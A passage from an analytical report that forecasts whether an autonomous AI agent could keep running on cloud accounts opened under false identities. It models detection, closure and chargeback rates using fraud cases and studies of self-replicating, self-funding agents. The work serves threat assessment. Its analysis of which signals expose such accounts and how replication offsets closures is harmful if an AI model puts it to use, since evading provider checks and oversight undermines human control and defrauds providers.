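The Andersen study's figure of one in three depends on the circumstances of large listed companies, so it may not be a good estimate of d for other kinds of fraud. A large listed company has a known address, publishes its financial statements and pays an outside auditor to check them. If its share price falls sharply, lawyers look for a reason to sue because a settlement could be worth millions. None of this applies to someone who opens a cloud account under a false name. But a cloud provider can monitor every account automatically and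 may hear from a bank within weeks, while a company can sometimes hide false financial statements for years, so it isn't obvious which of the two frauds is easier to detect.

The Andersen study itself shows how poorly a detection rate measured in one setting applies to another. Dyck and colleagues repeated it for the same offence, country and years, but with companies below $750 million in assets. They found that d for class-action fraud was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the larger companies. They suggest that lawyers have less reason to sue a small company because it has less money to pay them.

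Even a forecaster who borrowed d from corporate accounting would have to choose among estimates ranging from 0.06 to 0.52. If a provider's records show a success rate of 5 percent and include 90 percent of failed attempts, the odds formula gives a true success rate of 44 percent when d is 0.06 and 8 percent when d is 0.52.

A cloud provider could measure d itself, probably best through a random audit. It has a complete list of its accounts, including closed ones, and can see how each customer signed up, paid and used the service. It should sample accounts by the month in which they opened and wait long enough for payment disputes to arrive. The main weakness would be that even a good auditor might accept an invented customer as real if that customer pays every bill and behaves normally.

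The provider could also run its own version of the Andersen experiment. Suppose it randomly assigns 10,000 new accounts to unusually close review and another 10,000 to the normal process. If investigators confirm 160 frauds in the first group and 40 in the second, the normal process detects at most a quarter of frauds, because the close review will miss some too. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the provider doesn't have to argue, as Dyck and colleagues did, about whether one was more fraudulent to begin with. The provider would also have to apply the same standard of proof to both groups.

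A provider that wants to know how long false accounts survive could run a covert test. It could authorise an outside team to open a fixed number of accounts without telling its own reviewers. If the team opened 200 and the reviewers had found 50 of them after three months, d over that period would be 25 percent for the kinds of fraud the team had imitated, though it might be quite different for other kinds.

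Estimating undetected fraud from the overlap between two lists looks less promising. The obvious pair would be the provider's list of accounts closed for fraud and the banks' list of disputed card payments, but a dispute often causes the closure, so the overlap would be far too large and the estimate too small. Customers with invented identities and valid payments would be on neither list.

Outsiders can measure very little undetected fraud on their own. Card issuers know which payments their customers disputed but can't see what happened inside the cloud account. Companies that sell identity checks know who passed but often don't know what the customer did afterwards. Police sometimes seize a criminal business's records, which show the fraudsters' side of the trade, but the provider has the full list of accounts and the power to investigate them. Providers have commercial reasons to keep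 their fraud rates private. However, a forecaster would need only a few totals from an audit, such as how many accounts the provider had closed for fraud, how many of the rest it sampled and how many of those were fraudulent. Publishing these totals would not identify any customer or reveal how the provider's checks work.

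## One-time theft compared with continuing access

If a provider published the results of a random audit and a covert test, a forecaster would know how often false applications succeed. The forecaster still couldn't say whether an AI agent would succeed, because an acceptance rate high enough for a thief may be too low for someone who has to keep the account.

### What each goal requires

Let a be the probability that an attempt produces a working account, and let c be the average cost of an attempt. A thief who takes an amount V from each account and then abandons it makes a profit on average if

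aV > c.

If an attempt succeeds with probability a of 10 percent and costs c of $50, a thief needs ten attempts on average to get one working account, so each account costs c/a, or $500. A theft of $600 is therefore profitable on average. The thief needs enough money to cover a run of failures, because ten attempts in a row will all fail about 35 percent of the time. How long the account stays open after the theft makes no difference, because the condition doesn't include time.

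For continuing access, let v be the monthly surplus, meaning the value an account produces in a month after running costs, and let h be the monthly closure rate. If h stays the same, an account lasts 1/h months on average, counting the month in which it closes. It produces v/h over its life, so it can pay for its own replacement if

v/h ≥ c/a.

An account with a surplus of $200 a month and a closure rate of 30 percent produces $667 on average, which covers the $500 cost of a new one. At a closure rate of 50 percent it produces only $400, and an agent relying on such accounts would eventually run out of money. The agent would break even at a closure rate of av/c, or 40 percent.

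Close to that limit, the result depends on how the account's last month is counted. The $667 includes a full $200 for the month in which the account closes. If the account produces nothing that month, the total falls to $467, and the agent can no longer afford a replacement.

Fraud records often include the amount stolen, which is enough for the first condition, but they are much less useful for the second. A recorded loss of $600 could come from a single afternoon or from three months at $200 a month, so a forecaster who sees only the total can't work out v or h.

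### The chance of lasting a year

An agent can earn enough on average and still lose everything in one bad month. If all its accounts close at the same time, no copy is left running to open new ones.

At a closure rate of 30 percent, an account has a 70 percent chance of surviving each month. The chance that it lasts a year is 0.7¹², or 1.4 percent. An agent with three accounts loses all of them in the same month with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If it always gets back to three accounts before the next month begins, the chance that it keeps at least one throughout the year is

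(1 − 0.027)¹² = 0.72,

or 72 percent. Most of this improvement comes from replacing closed accounts. If the agent started with three and never replaced any, the chance that at least one would still be open after a year is only 4 percent.

Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance each month of an event that closes every account at once. For example, the provider might discover that they all belong to the same customer. The chance of lasting a year falls to

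(0.95 × 0.973)¹² = 0.39,

or 39 percent. Opening more accounts helps less than one might expect:

| Accounts at the start of each month | Chance of lasting a year, no shared risk | Chance of lasting a year, 5% monthly shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 32% | 17% |
| 3 | 72% | 39% |
| 5 | 97% | 52% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 54% |

The last column can't rise above 54 percent, because that is the chance of a year without a shared event (0.95¹²).

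The calculation assumes that account closures are independent of each other apart from the shared event, that the risks stay the same from month to month, and that the shared event is no more likely for an agent with ten accounts than for an agent with two. The last assumption is doubtful, since every new sign-up gives the provider another chance to connect the accounts.

Replacing closed accounts is also less reliable than assumed in the calculation. Three accounts have an average of 0.9 closures a month, and replacing them at $500 each uses $450 of their $600 surplus. After a run of failed attempts at replacement, the agent would start the next month with only one or two accounts. With replacement this unreliable, its chance of lasting a year would be between 4 and 72 percent, even without a shared risk.

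Two forecasters who agree about how long a single account lasts can still disagree widely about an agent's chance of success if they differ on the risk that its accounts will close together. To estimate that risk, they would need records showing which accounts belonged to the same offender and whether those accounts closed together.

### The delay before a chargeback

A chargeback takes time. According to Visa's 2024 dispute guidelines for merchants, the cardholder's bank sends the dispute to the provider's bank, and the provider may be able to contest it with evidence.

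*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "blind period" for the days or weeks in which nobody knows whether a card payment was genuine. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay for payments that the payment company Ant International handled in April and May 2026. Of the chargebacks that had arrived by late October, 64 percent came within 30 days of the payment, 85 percent within 60, 94 percent within 90 and 99.4 percent within 120.

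Card network rules probably explain why so few arrive after that. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, a guide to the company's dispute software, lists a 120-day limit for Visa fraud disputes, including those over payments made without the physical card present.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives US cardholders 60 days to dispute a charge after the card issuer sends the first statement showing it. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. If the issuer sends the statement 30 days after the payment, the dispute might not be resolved until about 180 days after the payment. The rule covers what the issuer owes the cardholder, so it does not determine when a provider loses its money.

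A thief who needs only three days can finish before most chargebacks arrive. The bank may block the card sooner, but often not soon enough to prevent a quick theft. On the system that *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) examined, banks had blocked only 1 percent of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30 percent within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

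If a tenant pays for computing power every month and the bank blocks the card in the first ten days, the second payment will fail. If the card still works, the first payment can lead to a chargeback while the tenant is using the account. Suppose a tenant pays on days 0, 30 and 60, and every payment eventually leads to a chargeback, with the delays that Han and colleagues measured. By day 90, the first payment alone will have led to a chargeback in 94 percent of cases, so at most 6 percent of such tenants will have avoided one.

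Starting again with a different card would not solve the problem, because each new payment can also lead to a chargeback. A tenancy can outlast the delay only if nobody disputes the payments or the provider keeps the account open anyway. Cardholders sometimes overlook a charge, but a forecaster who expects an agent to last a year on stolen cards has to assume that this happens repeatedly.

The delay can also make a recent fraud look more successful than it was. If chargebacks follow the Ant timetable, a provider that counts them 30 days after payment will miss about a third of them.

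### Accounts that fraudsters choose to empty

Some fraudulent accounts are short-lived because the fraudster decides to end them. The US Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme*, part of its guidance on synthetic identities (which combine real and invented personal details), describes two ways of taking goods or cash on credit without paying. In one, the fraudster uses the credit quickly and never makes a payment. In the other, called a bust-out, the fraudster keeps accounts in good standing for months or often years, usually gaining higher credit limits, then uses all the available credit in a short time and stops paying.

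A bust-out takes long preparation but ends in a single large theft, for which the fraudster gives up the account. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites an industry estimate that the average unpaid balance was $15,000 per case of synthetic identity fraud in 2016. The paper also notes that lenders often record these losses as ordinary credit losses, so they can be missing from fraud figures, just as a cloud provider's bad debts can.

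Counting accounts that fraudsters choose to abandon can make the closure rate look too high. Suppose that each month a provider catches 10 of every 100 open fraudulent accounts, and fraudsters empty and abandon another 20. The records would show 30 accounts ending, which implies an average life of 3.3 months. Someone who wanted to keep using an account instead of emptying it might face only the 10 percent monthly risk of being caught, and so keep it for ten months on average. If the monthly surplus were $200, the account's total value would rise from $667 to $2,000.

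This correction works only if a cloud tenant is as hard to catch as a fraudster who is waiting to bust out. A card account with small purchases and punctual payments gives a bank little reason to investigate. An agent running rented machines day and night would give a cloud provider much more activity to review, so the closure rate for such accounts could be well above 10 percent.

Some evidence suggests that accounts in false names can stay in good standing. The Federal Reserve cites TransUnion's estimate that lenders write off less than 30 percent of likely synthetic accounts in a typical portfolio, and infers that the other 70 percent are behaving like normal customers for now. But TransUnion only suspected these accounts of being synthetic, and some may belong to real people. The Federal Reserve warns that a short credit history can make an immigrant look suspicious. The 70 percent is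 also the share of accounts that had not been written off, not a survival rate over any given period.

### How Charles Parks obtained cloud computing

The case of Charles Parks shows that a fraud can last for months without being an example of continuing access. The US Justice Department described the case in three press releases, beginning with *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. "Cryptojacking" means using someone else's computers or electricity without permission to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital coins by running calculations).

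From about January to August 2021, Parks opened many accounts with two well-known cloud providers under various personal and company names. He persuaded the providers to give him more computing power and let him pay later, and he deflected their questions about his data usage and unpaid bills. According to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he told one provider that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students, but neither the company nor the students existed.

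Parks used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero. He converted the cryptocurrency into dollars and spent the proceeds on a Mercedes-Benz, jewelry, first-class hotel rooms and travel. In a September 2022 YouTube video, he said he had spent the first ten days of the previous year creating a "crypto script" and had not worked for the rest of it.

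Police arrested Parks in Nebraska on April 13, 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, according to *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Case*. In 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and the car. The judge postponed deciding how much compensation he owed the providers.

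Parks recovered less than 30 cents for each dollar of computing he took. For a thief who wants cash, the haul V is the $1 million he recovered, not the $3.5 million the providers lost. At the same ratio, the $600 worth of computing in the earlier example would bring in about $171 in cash. With a 10 percent chance of success, the expected return would be $17, well below the $50 cost of an attempt.

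An agent that wanted to use the computing would avoid this loss, because it could use the full $600 worth. A forecaster who judged the appeal of cloud fraud by criminals' earnings could therefore underestimate its value to an agent. The difference would be smaller if the agent also had to sell some of the computing, or its output, to pay for other things.

The same figures show that Parks would have lost about $2.5 million if he had paid his bills, because he earned $1 million from $3.5 million worth of computing. The fraud brought in cash only because he let the bills accumulate, and each month of use gave the providers a larger debt to ask about. The constant closure rate in the second condition describes this arrangement poorly, because the risk of closure probably rises as the debt grows.

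The press releases mention unpaid balances but no stolen cards. This may help explain how Parks continued the fraud for about eight months, twice the 120 days in which nearly all of Ant's chargebacks arrived. If he used no stolen cards, there was no cardholder to complain, and the providers had to find the fraud themselves.

Parks's eight months covered numerous accounts, however. The press releases omit how many there were, how long each lasted, and whether the providers finally shut him out or he stopped on his own. Prosecutors also thought this case worth pursuing, so it provides little evidence of how long a typical cloud fraud lasts.

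### Break-even for an agent that earns money

An agent with a legitimate income could avoid the debts that Parks accumulated. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse an AI system that would earn money, buy its own computing power and continue without a human sponsor. Their break-even condition is that expected revenue over a given period must at least equal operating costs over the same period:

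E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are for running the AI model, using outside tools, renting computing and storage, paying transaction fees, and covering failures and retries.

The condition doesn't explicitly include the cost of replacing closed accounts. Qu and colleagues separately point out that an agent may depend on one host or on an account tied to an identity, and that shutting down that host or account can stop the agent however much money it has.

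A forecaster can include this cost with the symbols used earlier. Let C be the monthly operating costs for one account. An account that closes at a monthly rate h and costs c/a to replace adds hc/a to those costs, so the condition becomes

E[R] ≥ C + hc/a.

Since the surplus v is E[R] − C, this is the same as v/h ≥ c/a. In the example, closures add $150 a month to the cost of each account when h is 30 percent and $250 when it is 50 percent. An agent with a surplus of $200 a month looks comfortably self-funding on Qu and colleagues' formula but would fail at the 50 percent rate.

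For an agent that copies itself, Qu and colleagues add the condition that new copies must start faster than existing ones are shut down. If each account counts as one copy, a surplus of $200 a month pays for 0.4 new accounts a month at $500 each. That is more than the closure rate of 0.3, so the agent meets the condition.

An agent that gains accounts faster than it loses them on average could still easily fail if it starts with few accounts and no money in reserve. If new accounts and closures occur independently and at random at these average rates, then by a standard result in probability, an agent that starts with one account has a 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, chance of eventually having none. That chance falls to 0.75³, or 42 percent, if the agent starts with three accounts, and to about 6 percent if it starts with ten.

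Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of projects to the required standard. Newer agents may do considerably better. Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, but the source is a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder.

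Even if that income continued, it might leave little for replacing accounts. Qu and colleagues cite another system with a reported running cost of about $1 an hour, or $720 for a 30-day month. An income of $200 a week would total about $857 over the same period, leaving $137 before any other costs. If a new account costs $500, the agent could pay for replacements only if the monthly closure rate were at most 27 percent. The income and running cost come from different systems, so this only illustrates how thin the margin could be.

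Qu and colleagues answer the objection that agents can't earn enough by arguing that an agent could specialise in a few profitable tasks or operate only some of the time. Operating only some of the time would also reduce the need for unbroken access. If an agent could store a copy of itself cheaply and arrange for something to restart it later, it could resume after losing every running account in one month. The one-year calculation would then be too pessimistic, although the agent would still need somewhere to keep the copy and some way to pay for it.

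### When the bills are paid and nobody complains

An agent that pays its bills with money from honest work gives its cloud provider few chargebacks and no debts to investigate. The agent's own customers might ask for refunds if the work was poor, but such a commercial dispute would not show the provider that its customer was an AI agent.

The closure rate in fraud records could therefore be far too high for such an agent. Suppose a provider closes 30 percent of known fraudulent accounts each month, 24 percent because of chargebacks or unpaid bills and 6 percent because of identity reviews. An agent that paid honestly but had no valid identity might face only the 6 percent risk. Its account would have a 48 percent chance of lasting a year, compared with 1.4 percent at the full 30 percent rate. At $200 a month, the account's expected surplus would rise from $667 to $3,333.

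The 6 percent figure would be only a rough guide. Reviewers sometimes examine a customer's identity because a payment has already raised suspicion, so honest payments might reduce the risk further. But a provider that wanted to keep out unsupervised agents could introduce checks unrelated to payment, and records of past fraud would not show how well those checks worked.

Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue might turn to spam, phishing or other illicit activity if it paid better than honest work. Victims could then complain, which would make fraud records more relevant. If the agent stayed honest, a forecaster would learn more from cases where providers closed accounts over identity alone, even though the customer had paid every bill.

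## How long fraudulent accounts and services last

To estimate a closure rate, a forecaster needs records of when accounts opened and closed. The same records can produce very different estimates, depending on how the forecaster picks accounts from them.

In a hypothetical example, fraudsters open 100 accounts with a provider every day. The provider closes 99 of them after one day, and the other lasts 300 days. After a year, the provider's log shows that 99 percent of the accounts it closed had lasted a single day. Yet on any given day 399 fraudulent accounts are open, 99 of them short-lived and 300 long-lived accounts opened on different days, so about three quarters of the open accounts are long-lived. This difference is due to length bias, because a long-lived account can appear in 300 daily counts and a short-lived one in only one.

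| Question about the same accounts | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of new accounts last 300 days? | 1% |
| What share of the accounts open today last 300 days? | 75% |
| How long does the average new account last? | 4 days |
| How long does the average account open today last, from opening to closure? | 226 days |

The last figure is the average over the 399 open accounts, (99 × 1 + 300 × 300)/399.

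All four answers are correct, but for an agent that opens an account today, the relevant figure is the chance that a new account will last. Forecasts of continuing access should therefore use data on new accounts, tracked from the day they open. The 75 percent figure is useful for other purposes, such as estimating how much of a provider's capacity long-lived frauds use. A forecaster who used it as the chance that a new account will last would overestimate that chance by a factor of 75.

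The 1 percent figure can also mislead a forecaster who applies it to a whole operation. If accounts survive independently, a fraudster who opens one a day for 300 days will have three long-lived accounts on average and a 95 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Whether the fraudster can afford this depends on the replacement condition, which compares what an account earns with the cost of a new one.

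The closure rate also has to be broken down by account age. In the example, 100 of the 399 open accounts close each day, or 25 percent, but no individual account has a 25 percent chance of closing on a given day. A new account has a 99 percent chance of closing after its first day, and one that survives that day stays open for months.

Even the log of closures is reliable only when it covers a long enough period. If the provider had kept records for just the first 200 days, no long-lived account would have closed yet, and every account in the log would have lasted one day.

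### Accounts with no end date

A log of closures leaves out accounts that are still open. Say a provider follows 1,000 fraudulent accounts for 90 days and closes 600 of them, after ten days on average. A forecaster who looked only at the closed accounts would put the average life at ten days, although the other 400 were still open at day 90.

The remedy is to count the time every account spent open. The closed accounts were open for a total of 6,000 days and the others for 36,000, so there were 600 closures in 42,000 account-days, a rate of 1.4 percent a day. If that rate held steady, the average account would last 70 days, seven times the average for closed accounts alone. Statisticians call the 400 unfinished lifetimes "censored" because the records give only a minimum for each.

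This calculation assumes that the provider knows the 400 open accounts are fraudulent. A fraud that nobody notices isn't on the list of frauds, and if the fraudster leaves, the provider will record the departure of an ordinary customer. To include such cases, the forecaster would need a random audit or a record of all new accounts from the day they opened.

### Removals and survivors on Facebook

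Meta, Facebook's owner, took action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026). It estimates that the remaining fake accounts made up about 4 percent of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5 percent in the fourth.

Together, a flow and a stock give an average lifetime. In a steady state,

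accounts open at one time = accounts closed per day × average life in days,

which queueing theorists call Little's law. The fourth-quarter removals come to about 12 million a day. If Facebook has two billion daily users, 5 percent of them is 100 million fake accounts, and the average fake lasts a little over eight days. The two billion is a round number for illustration. Social Media Today arrived at more than 140 million fakes by applying 4 percent to the 3.54 billion users of all Meta's apps, but the percentage describes Facebook alone.

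Account lifetimes could vary widely around the eight-day average. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes that the company detects many fake accounts within minutes of creation. If nine in ten of the removed accounts lasted an hour, the remaining tenth would have to last 83 days on average to produce a stock of 100 million. The eight-day average may also be too low, because the prevalence estimate covers only accounts in daily use, so it omits fakes that someone is saving for later.

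The number of fake accounts removed is a poor guide to how many remain. Meta acted against 1 billion accounts in the first quarter of 2025 and 687 million in the second, while its estimate of the share of monthly users that were fake rose from 3 percent to 4 percent. Its later estimates can't be compared with these because they refer to daily users.

In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) states that its automated systems found 99.9 percent of the accounts removed in the fourth quarter before any user reported them. This percentage covers only removed accounts, so it would be the same whether Meta had missed a million fake accounts or a billion, and it is not the probability that a fake account is detected.

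Meta's figures leave out the millions of sign-ups it blocks every day, so they describe only the fake accounts that got through. They also count a personal profile made for a pet as fake. Some removals are mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at around 91 percent, though this covers all kinds of violation and may be higher or lower for fake accounts.

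### Two ways of timing Twitter accounts

Early research on spam accounts began with accounts that a platform had already removed. For *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (2011), Thomas, Grier and colleagues collected 1.8 billion tweets over seven months from August 2010 and identified 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended. They checked a sample by hand and estimated that 93 percent of these accounts belonged to spammers. Twitter had suspended 77 percent of the spam accounts within a day of their first tweet and 92 percent within three days.

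Those percentages resemble the 99 percent in the provider's log. They cover spammers whom Twitter caught, and they measure an account's life from its first tweet, so an account that sat unused for six months and was suspended a day after it began tweeting counts as lasting one day. Other evidence from the same period suggests that many spam accounts lasted longer. In early 2010, a spam campaign used 1,850 accounts that only told people they had won a prize. When researchers checked the accounts later, Twitter had suspended only a quarter of them.

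Cola, Mazza and Tesconi (2023), in *Twitter Newcomers*, followed 510,841 new accounts that they found in the second half of April 2020, on average 16 seconds after their creation. A forecast needs this design because the sample includes the accounts that survive. Within 21 days, Twitter had suspended 24.5 percent of the accounts. Two years later, 63.8 percent were still enabled.

The risk of suspension fell steeply with age. After the first three weeks, Twitter suspended another 16,673 accounts in about two years, or roughly 0.2 percent a month of the accounts that had survived until then. After two years, 326,075 of the half million accounts remained, compared with the roughly 30 that would be expected if the risk of the first three weeks had continued. Most of the difference probably has nothing to do with skilled fraudsters, since many of the surviving accounts were unused or honest. But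 the two-type model predicts a falling risk for any mixed group.

The study also shows that an account's recorded end can come long after its useful life. About 90 percent of the suspended accounts had stopped interacting within a day of registration, but only 4 percent of the suspensions in the first 21 days came on the first day, while 82 percent came on the sixteenth. Cola and colleagues think it plausible that Twitter froze most of the accounts soon after creation and suspended them in bulk two weeks later. If so, comparing suspension dates would overstate how much slower Twitter had become since 2011. For someone who needs to use an account, the useful life was usually less than a day, not 16 days. A cloud provider that blocks a customer's machines at once and closes the account two weeks later would create the same gap in its records.

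Following every account does not reveal which survivors are fake. Cola and colleagues took the 56,525 accounts that were still enabled after two years and had posted at least 20 tweets, and used a program to estimate how likely each was to be automated. The program classed about 65 percent of them, or some 37,000, as potential bots. If all of these broke Twitter's rules, a log of suspensions would miss a group of violators about a quarter as large as the 142,000 accounts that Twitter had suspended by then. That is a big assumption, because such programs make mistakes and an automated account can be legitimate.

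An operation can also last much longer than its accounts. Thomas and colleagues examined five of the largest spam campaigns on Twitter, which together used 145,000 accounts and sent 22 percent of the spam in their data. The campaigns lasted from days to months, although Twitter suspended most spam accounts within a day. A forecaster therefore has to look at whole operations to learn how long fraudsters can keep going.

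### Automated Libra and free cloud computing

Of these operations, the most similar to an agent renting computers is Automated Libra, a South African group named by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group opened accounts in bulk to mine cryptocurrency with the small amount of free computing that many cloud companies give new customers, and it used some paid services without paying for them.

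Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* traces the group's activity back to August 2019 and puts its peak in November 2022, more than three years later. The start is uncertain, because Unit 42 has only medium confidence that the mining began in early 2020. The group created more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them with Heroku.

At its peak the group created three to five accounts a minute on the software-hosting site GitHub. That pace must have been exceptional over the three years, unless Unit 42's count missed most of the accounts. Excluding Heroku, the count includes roughly 30,000 accounts across all other platforms, which would take about five days to create at four a minute. Unit 42 warns that its count is incomplete, so the true number could be a good deal higher.

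These numbers come from more than 250 gigabytes of the group's own data, so they are much larger than what outsiders first saw. TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* reports that when the security company Sysdig exposed the campaign in October 2022, it had found 2,000 Heroku accounts, which is 2 percent of the number in the group's data. The difference shows how little of an operation may be visible from outside, but 2 percent is not a measurement of the detection probability, because the group may have opened some of the other accounts later and Sysdig was not trying to count them all. Even the visible part is uncertain, since TechRadar gives more than 30 GitHub accounts and Tech Newsday's *Hackers exploit GitHub, Heroku and Buddy services to mine crypto* (2022) gives 300.

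Nobody has published the group's income. Tech Newsday says the profit from each account was tiny and the cryptocurrency the group chose was only marginally profitable. It reports that researchers thought the operation might be an experiment or an attempt to gain control of a cryptocurrency's network. One of the largest unpaid bills Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspects others were much larger. Charles Parks's bills, by contrast, came to millions of dollars.

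The group normally used an account until the free time or credit ran out and then moved on, so the end of the account was part of the plan, as it is in a bust-out. The group kept finding new accounts for a long time, which is evidence of continuing access. But each account provided only a little computing, probably far too little to run a large AI model, and companies are likely to check customers more carefully before giving them expensive machines. A forecaster can conclude from this case that automated sign-up worked on a large scale at some companies in 2022, but not that it would work where the computing is valuable.

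### Spam merchants and their banks

People who sold counterfeit drugs and pirated software through spam had plenty of websites and email addresses, but they also needed to take card payments. That requires a merchant account with a bank that belongs to a card network such as Visa. An AI agent that wanted to take card payments for its services would need something similar.

Many of the sellers worked through affiliate programmes, which supplied the goods, processed payments and paid spammers a commission on each sale. Estimates of these programmes' lifetime revenue range from $12 million to $92 million. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied the programmes' banking relationships over two years, partly by making test purchases. A purchase shows which bank handles the payment, which sellers otherwise have little reason to disclose.

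Few banks were willing to do this business. In an earlier study, researchers at two University of California campuses bought drugs and herbal remedies, and three financial companies handled 95 percent of the card payments, according to the news site Krebs on Security. In later purchases that also included pirated software and fake antivirus programs, 12 banks processed most of the payments.

This made the sellers vulnerable to complaints. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. When a brand owner complains, the card network warns the merchant's bank that it may be fined. Unless the bank contests the complaint, it must prevent further sales of that kind or face rising fines. The passage quoted in Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers* indicates that merchant accounts typically closed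 within a month of a complaint.

The month is counted from the complaint, and some of the accounts had been in use for an extended period before then, so they lasted longer in total. Without complaints, they might have lasted much longer. The closure rate depended on how hard brand owners tried to get accounts closed, so a forecaster who used the rate from a year when they made little effort would have underestimated the risk of closure the following year.

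In November 2011 Microsoft began filing complaints about merchants selling pirated copies of its software. On 20 November an affiliate programme told its advertisers that its bank had suddenly frozen its accounts and that it had to stop accepting traffic for pirated software. Two days later a notice announced that a programme would close while it looked for a new way to process payments. The following January a leading affiliate wrote that the trade was coming to an end. The timing suggests that the complaints caused these closures. The messages come from the sellers themselves, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate their difficulties to their own partners.

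Automated Libra could lose thousands of accounts and carry on because new ones were easy to get. Replacement merchant accounts were scarce, so losing a single bank could stop a spam programme. Closures of merchant accounts therefore mattered more, though their rate may have been lower than for free cloud accounts.

### MaxiDed and seized records

MaxiDed rented servers to customers who wanted a host that would tolerate abuse. Dutch police seized its systems in 2018, and Noroozian and colleagues analysed the databases in *Platforms in Everything* (2019). They found that the servers came from hundreds of ordinary hosting companies, so no single supplier could have put MaxiDed out of business by refusing to deal with it. Profit margins were very slim, and the researchers thought even slightly higher costs might have made the business unsustainable.

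MaxiDed kept its name and customers for years while the machines behind it changed. It was a business with human operators, not a single customer in disguise, and a police operation ended it rather than a provider's routine review. Its thin margins show that an operation can survive for years without earning enough to absorb a modest rise in the cost of replacing what it loses, and any forecast of income should allow for this.

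Seized records avoid one selection effect because a criminal business's own database includes customers and servers that outsiders never noticed. If investigators get the whole database, they don't have to estimate what share of the business was visible.

But seized records exist only for operations that police raided, and length bias affects raids too. Suppose 100 illegal hosting firms last six months each and ten last five years each. If police raid 2 percent of the firms in operation in any year, they can expect to raid one short-lived firm and one long-lived one. Half of the seized databases will then come from long-lived firms, although these are only 9 percent of all the firms. A preference for large targets would increase the imbalance. Firms that went bankrupt after three months, or whose owners retired quietly, will rarely appear in seized records.

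A raid also cuts short the lifetime that researchers want to measure. The date when police seized MaxiDed's servers depended on when the police were ready to act, and the firm might otherwise have lasted another month or another decade.

The data on Automated Libra have a similar weakness, even though they did not come from a raid. Unit 42 could study the group in such detail only because it obtained the group's files, and a more careful group might not have left its files accessible.

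### North Korean workers in remote jobs

North Korean IT workers have obtained remote jobs at American companies by posing as other people, often under stolen identities. To be paid every month, the worker has to keep the false identity in good standing. According to the US Justice Department, people living in the United States helped the workers get and keep the jobs. An Arizona woman who pleaded guilty in 2025 took part in such a scheme from 2020 to 2023.

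The scheme as a whole lasted three years, but individual jobs within it may have been much shorter. A worker who loses one job can apply for another, so here too the operation can last longer than any single job.

An employer who gets competent work for the salary has less reason to look closely than a provider with an unpaid bill. The workers are therefore probably better evidence than stolen cards about the agent that pays its bills. But the workers are people, who could answer an interviewer's questions and get help from others inside the country when a task required someone there. Because the court cases involve such teams, they don't show how long a false identity would last if software had to maintain it alone.

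Prosecutors learn about these schemes through a helper, an identity theft victim or a suspicious employer. A worker who used a willing friend's identity and left on good terms after a year would be much harder to find. The prosecuted cases may therefore understate how long a carefully maintained identity lasts. They may also overstate the size of the typical scheme, because a helper who serves many workers leaves more traces than one who serves a single friend.

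### What each operation had to replace

Each of the four operations kept something stable and replaced the rest:

| Operation | What it kept | What it replaced | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Libra | Its software and operators | Cloud accounts, in tens of thousands | None reported by Unit 42 |
| Spam merchants | The affiliate programme | Merchant accounts and banks | Some closed when banks cut them off |
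| MaxiDed | Its name and customers | Rented servers | Police seizure |
| North Korean workers | The workers and their helpers | Jobs and false identities | Arrests ended some schemes |

The North Korean workers' false identities had to last longest, since an employee can't change names from week to week. Automated Libra needed its accounts for the shortest time, because it could discard each one as soon as its free allowance ran out. It also relied least on people for its daily work, but someone still had to write the software and adapt it when a platform changed. None of the four cases involved software running for months without human help.

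How long an operation lasted is a poor guide to how quickly its accounts were closed. Automated Libra lasted for years on accounts that it used up quickly, while a spam programme with a few stable merchant accounts could close within days of losing its bank. To compare them, a forecaster would need to know how long each account lasted, how long it took to replace and how many the operation could survive losing at once. Public evidence covers how long social media accounts last, where replacement is cheap, but there is little more than anecdote about the other two.

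## Forecasting AI agents from fraud data

Some analysts use human crimes as examples rather than to estimate success rates. The 2026 report on AI systems that could run cyber campaigns for months concludes that such systems would have several viable ways to obtain computing power and money, although an agent would struggle to set up its own infrastructure without an operator's help. Its evidence includes past human crimes, such as the North Korean workers' remote jobs.

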